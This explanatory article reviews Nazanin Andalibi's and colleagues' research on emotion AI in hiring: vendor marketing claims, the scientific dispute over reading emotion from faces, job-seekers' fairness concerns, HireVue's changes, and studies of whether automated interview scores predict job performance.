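# Nazanin Andalibi's studies of emotion AI in hiring and job interviews

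## How emotion AI is used in hiring, and how fairness in hiring is judged

Emotion AI, also called emotion recognition, is software whose makers say it can infer emotions or related inner states from data such as faces, voices or text. It grew out of affective computing, a field the computer scientist Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s. Some employers use it on their staff, for example to monitor calls with customers. Others use it on job applicants, for example in asynchronous video interviews, where candidates record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Nazanin Andalibi mentions both uses in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an overview for the magazine Interactions.

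Andalibi is an associate professor at the University of Michigan School of Information who studies human-computer interaction, or how people use computing systems and how those systems affect them. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation gave her a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth nearly $650,000 over five years. The project covers emotion AI in workplaces and hiring interviews, as Hindi reported in *Nazanin Andalibi receives prestigious NSF CAREER award* (2023). She and her colleagues analyzed the websites of 229 vendors in a 2023 paper on hiring, then published studies of job-seekers' views in 2024 and 2025.

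### From a recorded answer to a ranking

Emotions influenced hiring long before emotion AI. *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services* (Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the 229-vendor study, cites research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that interviewers look for people who excite them as well as people who can do the job. A candidate who noticed an interviewer's excitement could in turn use it to ask for a higher salary. Employers have also long tried to learn what people don't choose to show. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes how personality tests were commonplace by the 1960s and lie detectors were widespread by the late 1970s. A 1988 law then barred most private US employers from using lie detectors.

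Patent applications give an unusually detailed public account of how emotion AI is supposed to work. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) read 86 US applications for systems that could target workers or job candidates, including 11 for use in job interviews. Patent applicants have reasons to write broadly and may never build what they describe. Still, the designs are similar enough that one can trace a single interview answer through them.

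A candidate for a customer-service job might have two minutes to describe a time they calmed an angry customer. The webcam records their face, the microphone records their voice, and speech recognition turns their words into text. Of the 86 applications, 37 used speech, 25 used facial images and about 40 used text, and most combined several kinds of data. Some used a much wider range of data. One design, whose targets included interviewees, listed purchase history, medical data, criminal history and the weather among its possible inputs.

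The software then reduces the recording to measurements called features, such as the position of the brows and the corners of the mouth, the pitch and speed of the voice, the pauses, and the choice of words. A model trained on examples that people labeled with emotion words then assigns the recording the word that fits best, such as "enthusiastic". Some designs detect only anger, others choose from lists of between 3 and 22 emotions, and others rate how pleasant the feeling is and how aroused the person is. In 41 of the applications, Boyd and Andalibi found no description of the training examples.

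The system turns emotion labels into scores by rating the strength of each label and combining the ratings. One application computes separate empathy scores from the candidate's voice, keywords and face, then an overall score. An employer can then sort the candidates by score and watch only the recordings of those near the top. The recruiter sees a report or a ranking, but candidates aren't shown the labels, such as "enthusiastic", their scores or the cut-off. Many may not know they were analysed this way. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues write that candidates undergo the analysis "unwittingly", and Noura Howell (2025), who studies emotion AI at Georgia Tech, says it has "quietly" shaped hiring decisions.

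Emotion AI in hiring relies on two inferences, and each needs its own evidence. The first is from expression to feeling, such as that a person's face and voice mean they are enthusiastic. The second is from feeling to job performance, such as that a person who is enthusiastic in the recording will be good with angry customers. Either inference can be wrong when the other is right. Boyd and Andalibi give the example of a worker who shares a customer's frustration. The software may correctly detect a negative emotion and mark the worker down for it, even though the employer wants that empathy.

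There seems to be little evidence that candidates' emotions predict their job performance. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi write that claims of better organizational outcomes from emotion AI "are not scientifically well-established", but a little later they describe the potential benefits to organizations as well established, citing the same two industry sources. A proper test in hiring would compare candidates' emotion scores with their later job performance, though it would still miss the people the software had screened out.

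### Why psychologists dispute the reading of faces

The idea that expressions reveal feelings has a long scientific history. The psychologist Paul Ekman held that people everywhere show a few basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) in the same way. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes his best-known work, in which he asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show, for instance, how they would look if their child had died. American participants recognized these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans recognized posed American ones. Most emotion AI still sorts faces into categories like Ekman's, according to *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023). But the patent applicants who predicted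 from a list of emotions more often made up their own list than used his.

The classic critical review is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They asked, among other things, whether people who feel a given emotion usually make the expected facial expression (reliability), whether that expression appears mainly with that emotion (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations (generalizability). They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary widely between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. Similar expressions also accompany quite different emotions.

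Specificity matters most for a hiring tool, because the tool has to infer the feeling from the smile. A real correlation can still make a poor test. In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates, 30 are enthusiastic, and 60 percent of them smile broadly. Of the other 70, 40 percent also smile broadly, from nerves or politeness. That makes 18 enthusiastic smilers and 28 unenthusiastic ones. Smiling is correlated with enthusiasm in this group, but a system that labels every smiler "enthusiastic" is wrong about 28 people out of 46.

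Most later experiments have added to the doubts. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded the facial movements of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of the 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability and specificity.

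By 2025 the debate had shifted to how much an observer can infer from a face without its context. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, a meta-analysis from that year, describes two current positions. Newer versions of basic emotion theory allow for context but still treat typical expressions as signals of particular emotions. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that observers make a best guess from everything available to them, including the face.

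*Beyond Valence and Arousal*, also from 2025, makes the most interesting case for the technology. It grants that when researchers let people in indigenous societies name an expression in their own words, the answers agree across cultures only on how pleasant and how aroused the face looks. But it argues that the face may carry information people can't see, and that sensitive cameras and stronger statistical methods could link patterns across the face to specific emotions. If so, software might one day outperform human observers. Success in the laboratory still wouldn't show that the software works in job interviews, where everyone has a reason to look keen.

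Better models alone will not close the gap. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that research has conflated three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers judge the feeling behind them, and how observers respond to a face's appearance, regardless of what the person feels. Employers need an answer to the second question, but training labels from outside observers mostly record how a face looked to them. Boyd and Andalibi cite a speech system that scored between 72 and 86 percent on three benchmarks, and point out that these figures measure agreement with human labelers. A system could score 100 percent by repeating the labelers' mistakes.

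### Three kinds of fairness, and two terms of criticism

Candidates can object to emotion AI in hiring on several grounds, not only accuracy. Researchers use the term "organizational justice" for people's judgments of how fairly an organization treats them, and they divide it into three parts.

Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of an outcome, such as who gets the job. A candidate with ten years in call centers may think it unfair to lose the job to a novice who smiled more broadly. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the process that leads to the outcome. The same candidate may object that facial movements are irrelevant to the work, or that nobody offered a way to correct a wrong emotion label, and may hold these objections even if hired. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of how an organization treats and informs people during the process. An employer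 may seem unfair in this sense if it doesn't tell candidates that software will analyze their faces, or if it rejects them without giving a reason.

All of these are perceptions, so they can differ from measured bias. Corvite and colleagues cite an experiment by Lauren Rhue in which facial emotion recognition assigned more negative emotions to Black faces, regardless of how much the person smiled. Candidates who never see their scores cannot complain of such a disparity. People could also find a system intrusive even if it made equally few errors for every group.

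Emotional labor, a term that recurs in Andalibi's work, means managing one's feelings, or their display, to meet the expectations of an employer or a job. For example, a flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger may change only their expression (surface acting) or try to feel differently (deep acting). Boyd and Andalibi argue that emotion AI adds to this labor because workers have to display the right emotions to a system as well as a supervisor. The more often the system errs, the more those two displays may have to differ, so the extra effort is greatest for the people whose emotions the software misinterprets most. In a recorded interview, no interviewer is present, and candidates have to guess what the software scores highly.

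Techno-solutionism means presenting a technology as the fix for a problem whose causes are social or organizational. An employer whose managers keep hiring people like themselves might leave the managers' criteria unchanged and buy software that promises to remove bias. Andalibi says in *Exploring Emotion AI and Justice*, a Digital Futures interview from her 2026 research stay in Stockholm, that emotion AI sold this way can hide root causes and worsen the problems it is meant to solve. The term is a criticism of how a tool is sold, so whether a given tool reduces bias still has to be tested.

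### The workplace studies

Andalibi's research on people who already have jobs provides much of the background for her work on hiring. In the patent study, 23 of the 86 applications described actions that could directly affect someone's employment, such as performance evaluations. The search dates from December 2020, but companies have continued to file emotion-reading patents. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists recent filings by Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta. Corvite and colleagues asked 395 US adults open-ended questions, and 32 percent saw no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work, even though the survey had just described a series of potentially beneficial uses. In *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), Andalibi adds that 51 percent raised privacy concerns and 36 percent feared that employers would take wrong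 inferences at face value. These percentages are not national estimates, because 106 of the 395 came from an oversample of people of color, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers in 2021. Only six knew that their employers used such software, and the other nine responded to scenarios based on the monitoring they already had. One of the six, a customer-service representative, said that when the system judged a worker not perky enough on a call, it sent the prompt "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!"

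## What 229 vendors promised employers

Employers usually first encounter emotion AI through a vendor's sales pitch. Roemmich and colleagues studied the pitches of 229 vendors, asking which hiring problems the vendors claim to solve, how the software is supposed to solve them, and what beliefs about technology the claims rest on.

### How the researchers found the vendors

The researchers first searched Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, for ten terms such as "emotion recognition", "emotional AI" and "sentiment analysis". They got few results, and the search missed vendors they already knew from news articles and market reports. One was Retorio, a video-interview company that a policy publication had listed as inferring people's emotional states. Its Crunchbase profile had only general tags such as "Machine Learning", and its website advertised "behavioral analytics AI" that revealed candidates'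 "soft skills". The researchers suggest that vendors used such vague terms partly because employers had tried to read candidates' inner states long before computers, and the trade already had its own words for it. They add that vendors may also have wanted to avoid the kind of criticism that HireVue, a leading video-interview company, had attracted.

The team collected every vendor listed under eight human-resources tags, from "Recruiting Software" to "Employee Recognition", on Crunchbase and three software review sites (G2, TrustRadius and Capterra). That gave them 3,195 vendors. Four researchers divided the list and read the websites by hand. They kept a vendor if its site was in English, marketed the product for hiring decisions, and mentioned inferring candidates' emotions or "other affective phenomena". By July 2021, after about three months, they had 229.

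The 229 vendors are about 7 percent of the list, but that doesn't mean 7 percent of hiring software used emotion AI. Many of the 3,195 vendors sold products unrelated to hiring. Some may have described their emotion AI too vaguely for a reader to spot, and the researchers say they can't be certain that all 229 really used it. The count also gives a start-up with no customers the same weight as HireVue, which had about 700. The share of employers who used such software, or of candidates who faced it, could be much higher or lower than 7 percent.

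The first author labeled each claim in a random subset of the sites to produce a first codebook. Three researchers then worked through the rest line by line, using the vendors' own words as labels where they could. They met weekly to group the labels into themes and settle differences. They did not calculate inter-rater reliability, a measure of how often people who label the same text independently choose the same label. They argue that the measure suits studies whose labels are the result, whereas they used labels as a step towards an interpretation. They add that vendors are powerful companies, and that repeating the vendors' claims without interpretation would reproduce the imbalance of power between employers and candidates.

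This is a reasonable defense of the themes, since another team could find different themes in the same websites without either being wrong. It is a weaker defense of the choice of vendors, because whether a site mentions inferring emotions is closer to a yes-or-no question, and the paper doesn't report that a second reader checked the answers.

### What the vendors claimed

Roemmich and colleagues group the claims under three problems that vendors say employers have: inaccurate hiring, candidates who don't fit, and candidates who aren't what they seem. They link each problem to the corporate ideals vendors appeal to, the mechanism that would solve it, and an underlying belief about technology.

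| Problem | Example of a claim | Corporate ideals | Mechanism | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | "Improve Your [Organization's] Hiring Accuracy by 72%" (ZappyHire) | Data-driven decisions, continuous improvement | Creating affective value | Techno-omnipresence |
| Misfit | "find the perfect fit for the job" (HireOnboard) | Precision, loyalty | Informational and psycho-biological exclusion | Techno-omnipotence |
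| Inauthenticity | "find the genuine candidate" (Ducknowl) | Stability | Extracting affective value | Techno-omniscience |

Affective value is the paper's term for the worth a system assigns to a candidate based on inferred emotions and related traits. Suppose the software gives the call-center candidate 82 out of 100 for enthusiasm, and the employer considers only people who score above 75. The 82 is the candidate's affective value. Affective commodification occurs when the employer hires from the high scorers, because it is buying labor partly based on that score, whether or not the score is accurate. "Extracting" affective value means much the same as "creating" it, but stresses that the software is used to get information candidates did not choose to share.

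Employers paid for a pleasant manner long before anyone scored it. The researchers argue that emotion AI adds rules to hiring that candidates can't see, whereas candidates can often tell when they are boring a human interviewer and change the subject.

The mechanism for misfit has two parts, informational exclusion and psycho-biological exclusion. Informational exclusion means that the employer learns about the candidate while the candidate learns little about the employer or what the software inferred. In an ordinary interview, both sides can judge the fit. Candidates lose some of that chance when interviews are recorded, even if a person watches every answer. Psycho-biological exclusion means rejecting people for traits that vendors present as biological and fixed. The evidence for this is uneven. Good&Co's description of its measurements as "rooted in neuroscience and behavioral genetics"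 is clear enough. But the researchers also cite HireMojo's "Job Genome Project", where the genome may only be a metaphor, and a line from Jive, a workforce analytics vendor, about employees who "thrive naturally".

The three "techno-" terms borrow from descriptions of God. Techno-omnipresence is the belief that emotion AI can and should be everywhere, including in people's private feelings and in the recruiter's job. QPage, which sells automated interviews, told employers that choosing the right person is "well beyond ordinary comprehension" and a job for software. Techno-omnipotence is the belief that the software should have the power to decide who fits. Techno-omniscience is the belief that it can know who a person truly is. QPage's claim supports the researchers' reading well. They also treat the phrase "AI-powered" as a sign of belief in divine power, but this is less convincing evidence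 because nearly every software company uses the phrase.

The paper quotes about 30 of the vendors by name but doesn't count how many of the 229 made each claim, so a reader can't tell whether a theme was nearly universal or came from a minority. The researchers also say that websites show the uses vendors promote, and that finding out what employers do with the software needs a separate study. Promoted and actual uses can differ a lot. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported that only about 20 percent of HireVue's customers used its automated scoring. The rest had people review the videos.

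### The argument that "unbiased" is deceptive

The paper's most important argument concerns bias. Roemmich and colleagues hold that vendors deceive employers when they call their software unbiased. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Vendors blame bias on human judges. Elevatus, which analyzes video interviews, contrasted "reliable data" with "guesswork", and iMocha said its automated scoring "eliminates human error in grading".
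2. Vendors conclude that software is unbiased because no human does the judging. They generally don't point to any technical method for finding or reducing bias.
3. Software can be biased without a human judge, for example by race, gender or disability.
4. Scoring everyone by the same criteria doesn't make the criteria objective. Employers can often choose or adjust them, and Eightfold, another vendor, offered to configure every feature "to meet customer requirements". The result is "subjective hiring at scale".
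5. Employers who trust the vendor may stop looking for bias in their own hiring, so the claim hides the problem it promises to solve.

The third premise is enough to rebut the inference in the second. Removing one source of bias doesn't remove the others, and a biased scoring rule can affect far more applicants than a biased interviewer.

The fourth premise needs more care. An employer has to choose some criteria, and wanting patient people in a call center isn't a prejudice. The choice becomes unfair if the criterion has little to do with the work, or if the software measures it less accurately for some groups than for others. Consistency also has some value. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* points out that candidates can be lucky or unlucky in who interviews them, and when. Software that gives the same answer the same score removes that luck, even if the score is a poor measure.

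The second premise is the easiest to challenge because it generalizes about vendors without counting how many it describes. The paper's literature review cites Raghavan and colleagues, who found that a few vendors described testing their models for bias and removing the features that caused it. HireVue is a clear exception today. Among other tests, it applies the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's pass rate counts as evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50 percent of men pass, at least 40 percent of women should too. HireVue also trains its scoring models to keep the differences between groups small.

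The argument works against vendors whose only support for claiming less bias is that no human is involved, but it doesn't show that every claim of reduced bias is deceptive. Passing a bias test such as the four-fifths rule isn't enough, though, because choosing applicants by lottery would pass it too. An employer also needs to know whether the scores predict anything.

Outside checks can also find problems that a vendor's own tests miss. HireVue hired the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to examine one use of its software, assessing early-career candidates. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed those in between (ORCAA, 2021). The firm warned that its review was "not a comprehensive audit". According to Kahn, ORCAA gave HireVue mostly good marks but recommended that it look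 for bias against accents. ORCAA also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which the software had trouble scoring and passed to human reviewers.

### What HireVue dropped and what it kept

The 229 vendors sold different kinds of products. Some claimed to read emotions from recorded interviews. Equalture sold games that measure personality, which lasts longer than a feeling. Jive and Lattice tracked the mood of people who already had jobs. The researchers' phrase "other affective phenomena" covers all of these. Because vendors describe their products vaguely, a narrower definition might have missed real emotion AI. But evidence against one kind of product doesn't necessarily apply to another.

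In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company had said that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video, including the candidate's intonation and "emotions", and that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score. A few months later a spokesperson told The Sociable, in *Emotion analytics used in AI recruitment tools* (2020), that HireVue's assessments "have never 'read emotions'" or tried to guess candidates' inner states, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement that it collected data on emotions.

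In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. It said software had become so much better at analyzing language that the video no longer added much. In WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also said that facial analysis had been of some value to customers, but "it wasn't worth the concern".

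The company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4 percent even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The earlier 10 to 30 percent was a share of the score, not of predictive power. If both sets of figures are right, candidates' faces may have changed their scores a lot while doing very little to improve the predictions.

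At first, HireVue kept analyzing voices. WIRED reported that the software still used intonation, and when Roemmich and colleagues saved HireVue's website in mid-2021, the company still claimed to infer candidates' internal states from speech and text. By March 2022, it stated that its AI assessed no visual or audio aspects of an interview, including tone of voice (HireVue, 2022). But Grenier and Chartier-Edwards (2024) still wrote in *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy* that HireVue had kept its voice analysis.

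According to HireVue's 2025 statement, software now transcribes the answer, a language model turns the transcript into numbers, and a scoring model uses those numbers to predict how trained human raters would score the answer. There is a separate model for each of 19 competencies, such as adaptability or problem solving. The process does not analyze faces or tone of voice.

HireVue's interview scoring no longer counts as emotion AI under a narrow definition, but the company probably still qualifies under the 2023 study's broad one. It also sells games that it says measure how people "think, act, and feel" at work, and its 2026 guide for employers lists "Emotional Intelligence" and "Emotional Stability" among the things the games can measure. Even the interview models have included a competency called "Composure", though judging from a transcript how someone says they handled a crisis is quite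 different from judging whether they are nervous now.

### Whether automated interview scores predict job performance

Roemmich and colleagues call the vendors' methods pseudoscientific. The label is fair where vendors invoke genetics or claim to read feelings from faces, an inference psychologists dispute. But it doesn't fit all automated interview scoring, because some of it has passed real tests.

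The best evidence in its favor comes from the industry. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, tested 15 of HireVue's transcript-based models on real applicants. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. Among 1,124 people in five organizations, candidates' average scores correlated at 0.24 with measures of their job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The authors cite a figure of 0.32 for human-rated structured interviews, from a much larger body of research.

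Neither number is high. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58 of every 100 candidates with above-average scores would be above-average workers. The figure would be about 60 for human ratings and 50 for a coin toss. The software is therefore a little worse than a good human interviewer, but much cheaper. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not correct for employers having already screened some people out.

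*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study available on Amazon's research site, reports similar but weaker results. Its language-based scores for spoken answers correlated with supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.08 to 0.21.

It is less clear what such scores measure. Liff and colleagues found that their score for communication correlated more strongly with the software's other scores than with human ratings of communication. The models may partly be measuring how good an answer seems overall. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, found a similar problem in models they trained to estimate cognitive ability from mock interviews. Some of the models predicted related outcomes well, but there was limited evidence that they could tell one trait from another.

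None of these studies tested whether inferred emotions predict job performance. The closest test is a small validation study in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020), which used software to score applicants for "positive emotion" in recorded interviews at three companies in India and China. The study compared these scores with the results of separate interviews by company staff who hadn't seen the scores. The correlations were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.45, and only the last, from a group of 56 people, was statistically significant. That result shows only that interviewers may like cheerful applicants. The paper left job performance for future work.

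Existing evidence suggests that voice and facial behavior, the signals emotion AI relies on most, add little. Hickman and colleagues found that words predicted cognitive ability best and that voice and facial behavior added nothing to the prediction, much as Zuloaga had said of HireVue's models. Cognitive ability is not emotion, so a voice could still reveal something useful about, say, patience with customers. But nonverbal signals can also do harm. To explain why they used only text, Liff and colleagues cite research in which adding nonverbal behavior to the models widened the score differences between groups.

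Dropping video and sound doesn't remove every risk of bias, because the scores then depend on the transcript. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (2025) warns that speech recognition can be less accurate for some groups of speakers. The software can then score a garbled version of a candidate's good answer.

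## What job-seekers found unjust

*U.S. Job-Seekers' Organizational Justice Perceptions of Emotion AI-Enabled Interviews* (Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi, 2024) examined how fair candidates consider such interviews. The researchers interviewed 14 job-seekers who had experience of interviews with emotion AI, such as asynchronous video interviews. According to Andalibi's 2025 summary in *Interactions*, participants objected to inaccurate and discriminatory inferences, the loss of privacy, and the psychological strain of performing for the software.

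### What the 14 job-seekers objected to

The complaint about inferences is partly about distributive justice, because a wrong or prejudiced inference can keep someone from getting a job. Participants worried that the systems had built-in norms about how people should express emotion, such as expecting women to smile more, and that the software wouldn't recommend candidates who broke them. A model can learn such a norm without anyone programming it in. If the people who label the training examples expect women to smile, they may label a woman's neutral face "unfriendly" and a man's "serious", and the model can learn to do the same.

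The same norm raises a procedural objection, because the system holds women and men to different rules.

Participants feared that companies would sell or share what the software had inferred about them, or that it would leak. This privacy concern fits best under interactional justice, which covers how an employer treats and informs people, though a candidate could also call it a flaw in the procedure. Sharing would also make errors more harmful. A candidate whom one interviewer wrongly finds unenthusiastic can usually start afresh with the next employer, but if a vendor passed that label on, it could affect the candidate's later applications too.

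The psychological harm Andalibi describes is a form of emotional labor. Participants felt they had to display emotions in ways that were unnatural to them but that the system might read favorably.

Experiments on other kinds of automated assessment suggest that people change their behavior for a machine. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports that applicants who thought a machine was reading their files rated themselves as much more analytical than those who thought a person was. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to imagine applying to a fictional college with either a human or a machine reviewer. Those assigned the machine again emphasized their logic and downplayed their intuition. This could backfire in an interview with emotion AI, where a call-center candidate who assumes that machines prefer logic might give a flat, careful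 answer to software that rewards enthusiasm.

Other candidates exaggerate. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research in which applicants embellished their answers for an AI agent of a kind popular in the industry. The agent scored them as highly as applicants who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators who saw the videos generally marked the embellishers down. Some of the vendors in the 2023 study promised to help employers find the "genuine" candidate. If their products work like this agent, they may encourage candidates to embellish and then fail to detect it.

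Andalibi was surprised by how little the participants liked about these interviews. They appreciated only being able to do them remotely and in their own time, which she points out doesn't require AI. An employer can ask for recorded answers and have a recruiter watch them, as most of HireVue's customers did in 2021. The strongest reply is that an employer with thousands of applicants may offer everyone a recorded interview only because software can score them cheaply. That would support some kind of automated scoring, but software can score a transcript without inferring anyone's emotions.

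### How much 14 interviews can show

A small interview study is a good way to find out what kinds of objections people have and how they reason about them. If a fifth of job-seekers share a concern and researchers pick 14 job-seekers at random, the chance that at least one of the 14 has it is 1 − 0.8^14, or about 96 percent. For a concern that only one job-seeker in 20 has, the chance is about 51 percent. Fourteen interviews will therefore probably reveal the common objections and miss some of the rare ones.

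A small interview study can't show how common each objection is. If 7 of 14 randomly chosen job-seekers raised a concern, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all job-seekers who have it would run from 23 to 77 percent. Interview studies also seldom use random samples, and people with a grievance may be more willing to take part.

The limits of a 14-person sample matter most for the claim that participants valued only the format. One person is enough to show that an objection exists, but it is much harder to show that hardly anyone sees a benefit. If one job-seeker in ten was glad, say, to avoid a prejudiced interviewer, 14 randomly chosen participants would include none of them 23 percent of the time. In Corvite and colleagues' workplace survey, only about a third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves. That survey prompted people with possible benefits and wasn't about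 job interviews, so it doesn't contradict the interview findings. It is still a reason to doubt that job-seekers in general see as little good in the technology as these 14 did.

Candidates also can't easily tell what the software did with their answers. When HireVue stopped analyzing faces and, later, tone of voice, a candidate would probably have noticed no difference, since the webcam and the recorded answers remained. Someone who forced a smile after these changes would have felt the same strain, even if the software analyzed only the transcript. Candidates' accounts of such interviews are therefore good evidence of what it is like to believe that software is analyzing your emotions, but weak evidence of what a particular product measured.

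### Larger samples

Alexis Shore Ingber, a research fellow at Michigan, and Andalibi returned to the subject in *Emotion AI in Job Interviews* (2025), whose subtitle names injustice, emotional labor, identity and privacy as themes. The paper was one of five that listed Andalibi as an author at that year's FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, according to Hindi (2025), in *ACM FAccT 2025*.

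The two also worked on a broader survey, *Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States* (2025), in which nearly 600 people rated how comfortable they were with emotion AI in 11 contexts, including job interviews. UMSI's announcement of the results, *Feeling unheard* (2025), lists job interviews among the uses that caused particular unease. Comfort was low even in health care, the context with the highest ratings. Respondents were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise than with software that detects other emotions. That may help vendors who look for cheerful candidates, though their software would also identify candidates who don't appear cheerful.

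People of color were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than white people were, but job interviews were among the exceptions. This could mean that the two groups were about equally comfortable with its use in interviews or that people of color were less comfortable. UMSI also writes that "minorities" were significantly less comfortable with emotion AI, which is hard to reconcile with the more detailed result unless it refers to minorities other than racial ones.

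Hiring might be different because people of color have experienced more discrimination there, or expect more of it. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a paper on AI interviewers with human-looking avatars, cites research finding that members of minoritized groups judge the fairness of AI hiring in light of their own experiences. The survey result is consistent with this explanation but isn't a test of it.

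Surveys like this one can give a better estimate than 14 interviews of how widespread unease is. But many respondents may never have faced emotion AI in an interview, and people sometimes feel differently about a procedure once they have been through it.

### What applicants do when the interview changes

In one field experiment, researchers randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to asynchronous audio or video interviews, live online interviews or a control group. Asynchronous interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by more than half. Even the best-qualified applicants dropped out in large numbers, and the share who continued fell most among women. The researchers' experiment with hypothetical scenarios suggested that people were reacting to how competitive and fair they expected the process to be.

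The 14 job-seekers valued the convenience of asynchronous interviews, but in the experiment, fewer than half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued did so when the interview was asynchronous. The drop-off casts doubt on the idea that candidates like the format. Both findings can be true, because the interview study covered people who had experience of such interviews. Talking only to people who had recorded their answers would miss everyone who had quit, and those who quit probably liked the format least. Convenience may also matter a great deal to people who stay, such as those who can't take time off from another job, without being enough to keep the rest.

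The experiment can't show how much of the effect, if any, was due to emotion AI. Talking to a webcam with nobody on the other side may put people off, whether a person or software reviews the recording. If so, removing emotion AI would make these interviews fairer in some respects, but many applicants would still be unwilling to do them.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a larger experiment at a recruitment firm. AI voice agents interviewed some applicants, human recruiters interviewed others, and the rest could choose. Professional recruiters had not expected the AI agents to do better, but AI-led interviews led to 12 percent more job offers than human-led interviews for the same number of applicants. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomized the 67,056 that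 were eligible. The main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer. More applicants in the AI group also started work and stayed through the study's short follow-up period.

In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire after evaluating the interview and a standardized test. The AI asked the questions. Jabarian and Henkel therefore tested nearly the reverse of the systems that worried the 14 job-seekers, in which software judges the answers. Their result is good evidence that an AI interviewer can help people get jobs, but it isn't evidence for or against scoring their emotions.

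One kind of automated interview drove applicants away in the first experiment, while a different kind led to more offers in the second. Dropouts were probably not a large problem in the second, because its main comparison was between everyone assigned to each kind of interviewer, so applicants who gave up would have lowered the number of offers. If the AI interviews had driven away half of the applicants who would have completed a human one, the rest would have needed offers at 2.24 times the rate of those who completed human interviews to produce the 12 percent increase, which seems implausible. A voice agent holds a conversation, whereas a recorded interview gives the candidate no response, and this may be part of the reason the recorded interview put people off so much more. But the experiments also differed in their applicants and jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

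### Perceived injustice and measured discrimination

Employers have reasons to care whether candidates think a hiring process is just, even when the candidates are mistaken. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites research on 86 samples of applicants, which found that applicants' perceptions of a selection process were associated with how attractive they found the employer and whether they intended to accept an offer or recommend the employer to others. In *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring*, Babaee and Shank (2025) found that people were less interested in applying to organizations that use AI in hiring.

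Perceptions are much less useful as a test of discrimination. According to the review of AI recruitment, applicants can like a procedure that neither predicts job performance nor gives equal outcomes, and they can dislike one that does both. To find out whether software discriminates, researchers need to obtain its scores and compare the right ones.

The participants' worry about smiling shows how hard it can be to detect unfairness. Suppose that software takes 20 points from a woman who doesn't smile and 10 from a man who doesn't. Women have guessed this, so 80 percent of them smile, compared with 50 percent of men. On average, women lose 4 points and men lose 5. An auditor who compared only these averages might conclude that the software was fair to women. To find the double standard, the auditor would have to compare women and men who smiled equally little, and even then couldn't tell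 from the scores how much effort the women had put into smiling. In this example the job-seekers are right that the software is unjust, but a simple bias test misses it because so many women smile to avoid the penalty.

Candidates can also be wrong about how an AI tool will score them. The experiment with more than 3,000 applicants compared the judgments of professional recruiters with those of a commercial AI tool that most Fortune 100 companies use. The tool gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and gave men, white applicants and Asian applicants lower ones. Some women who quit because they expected an unfair process may therefore have scored higher with the tool than with a recruiter. This doesn't show that the tool was right, since either the recruiters or the software could have been biased, or that software that scores smiles or tone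 of voice would favor the same groups.

Some of the objections in the 2024 study don't depend on scores. A candidate who objects to a vendor selling a record of their apparent moods would still object if the record were accurate and they had got the job.

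## Disability, transparency and the proposed rules

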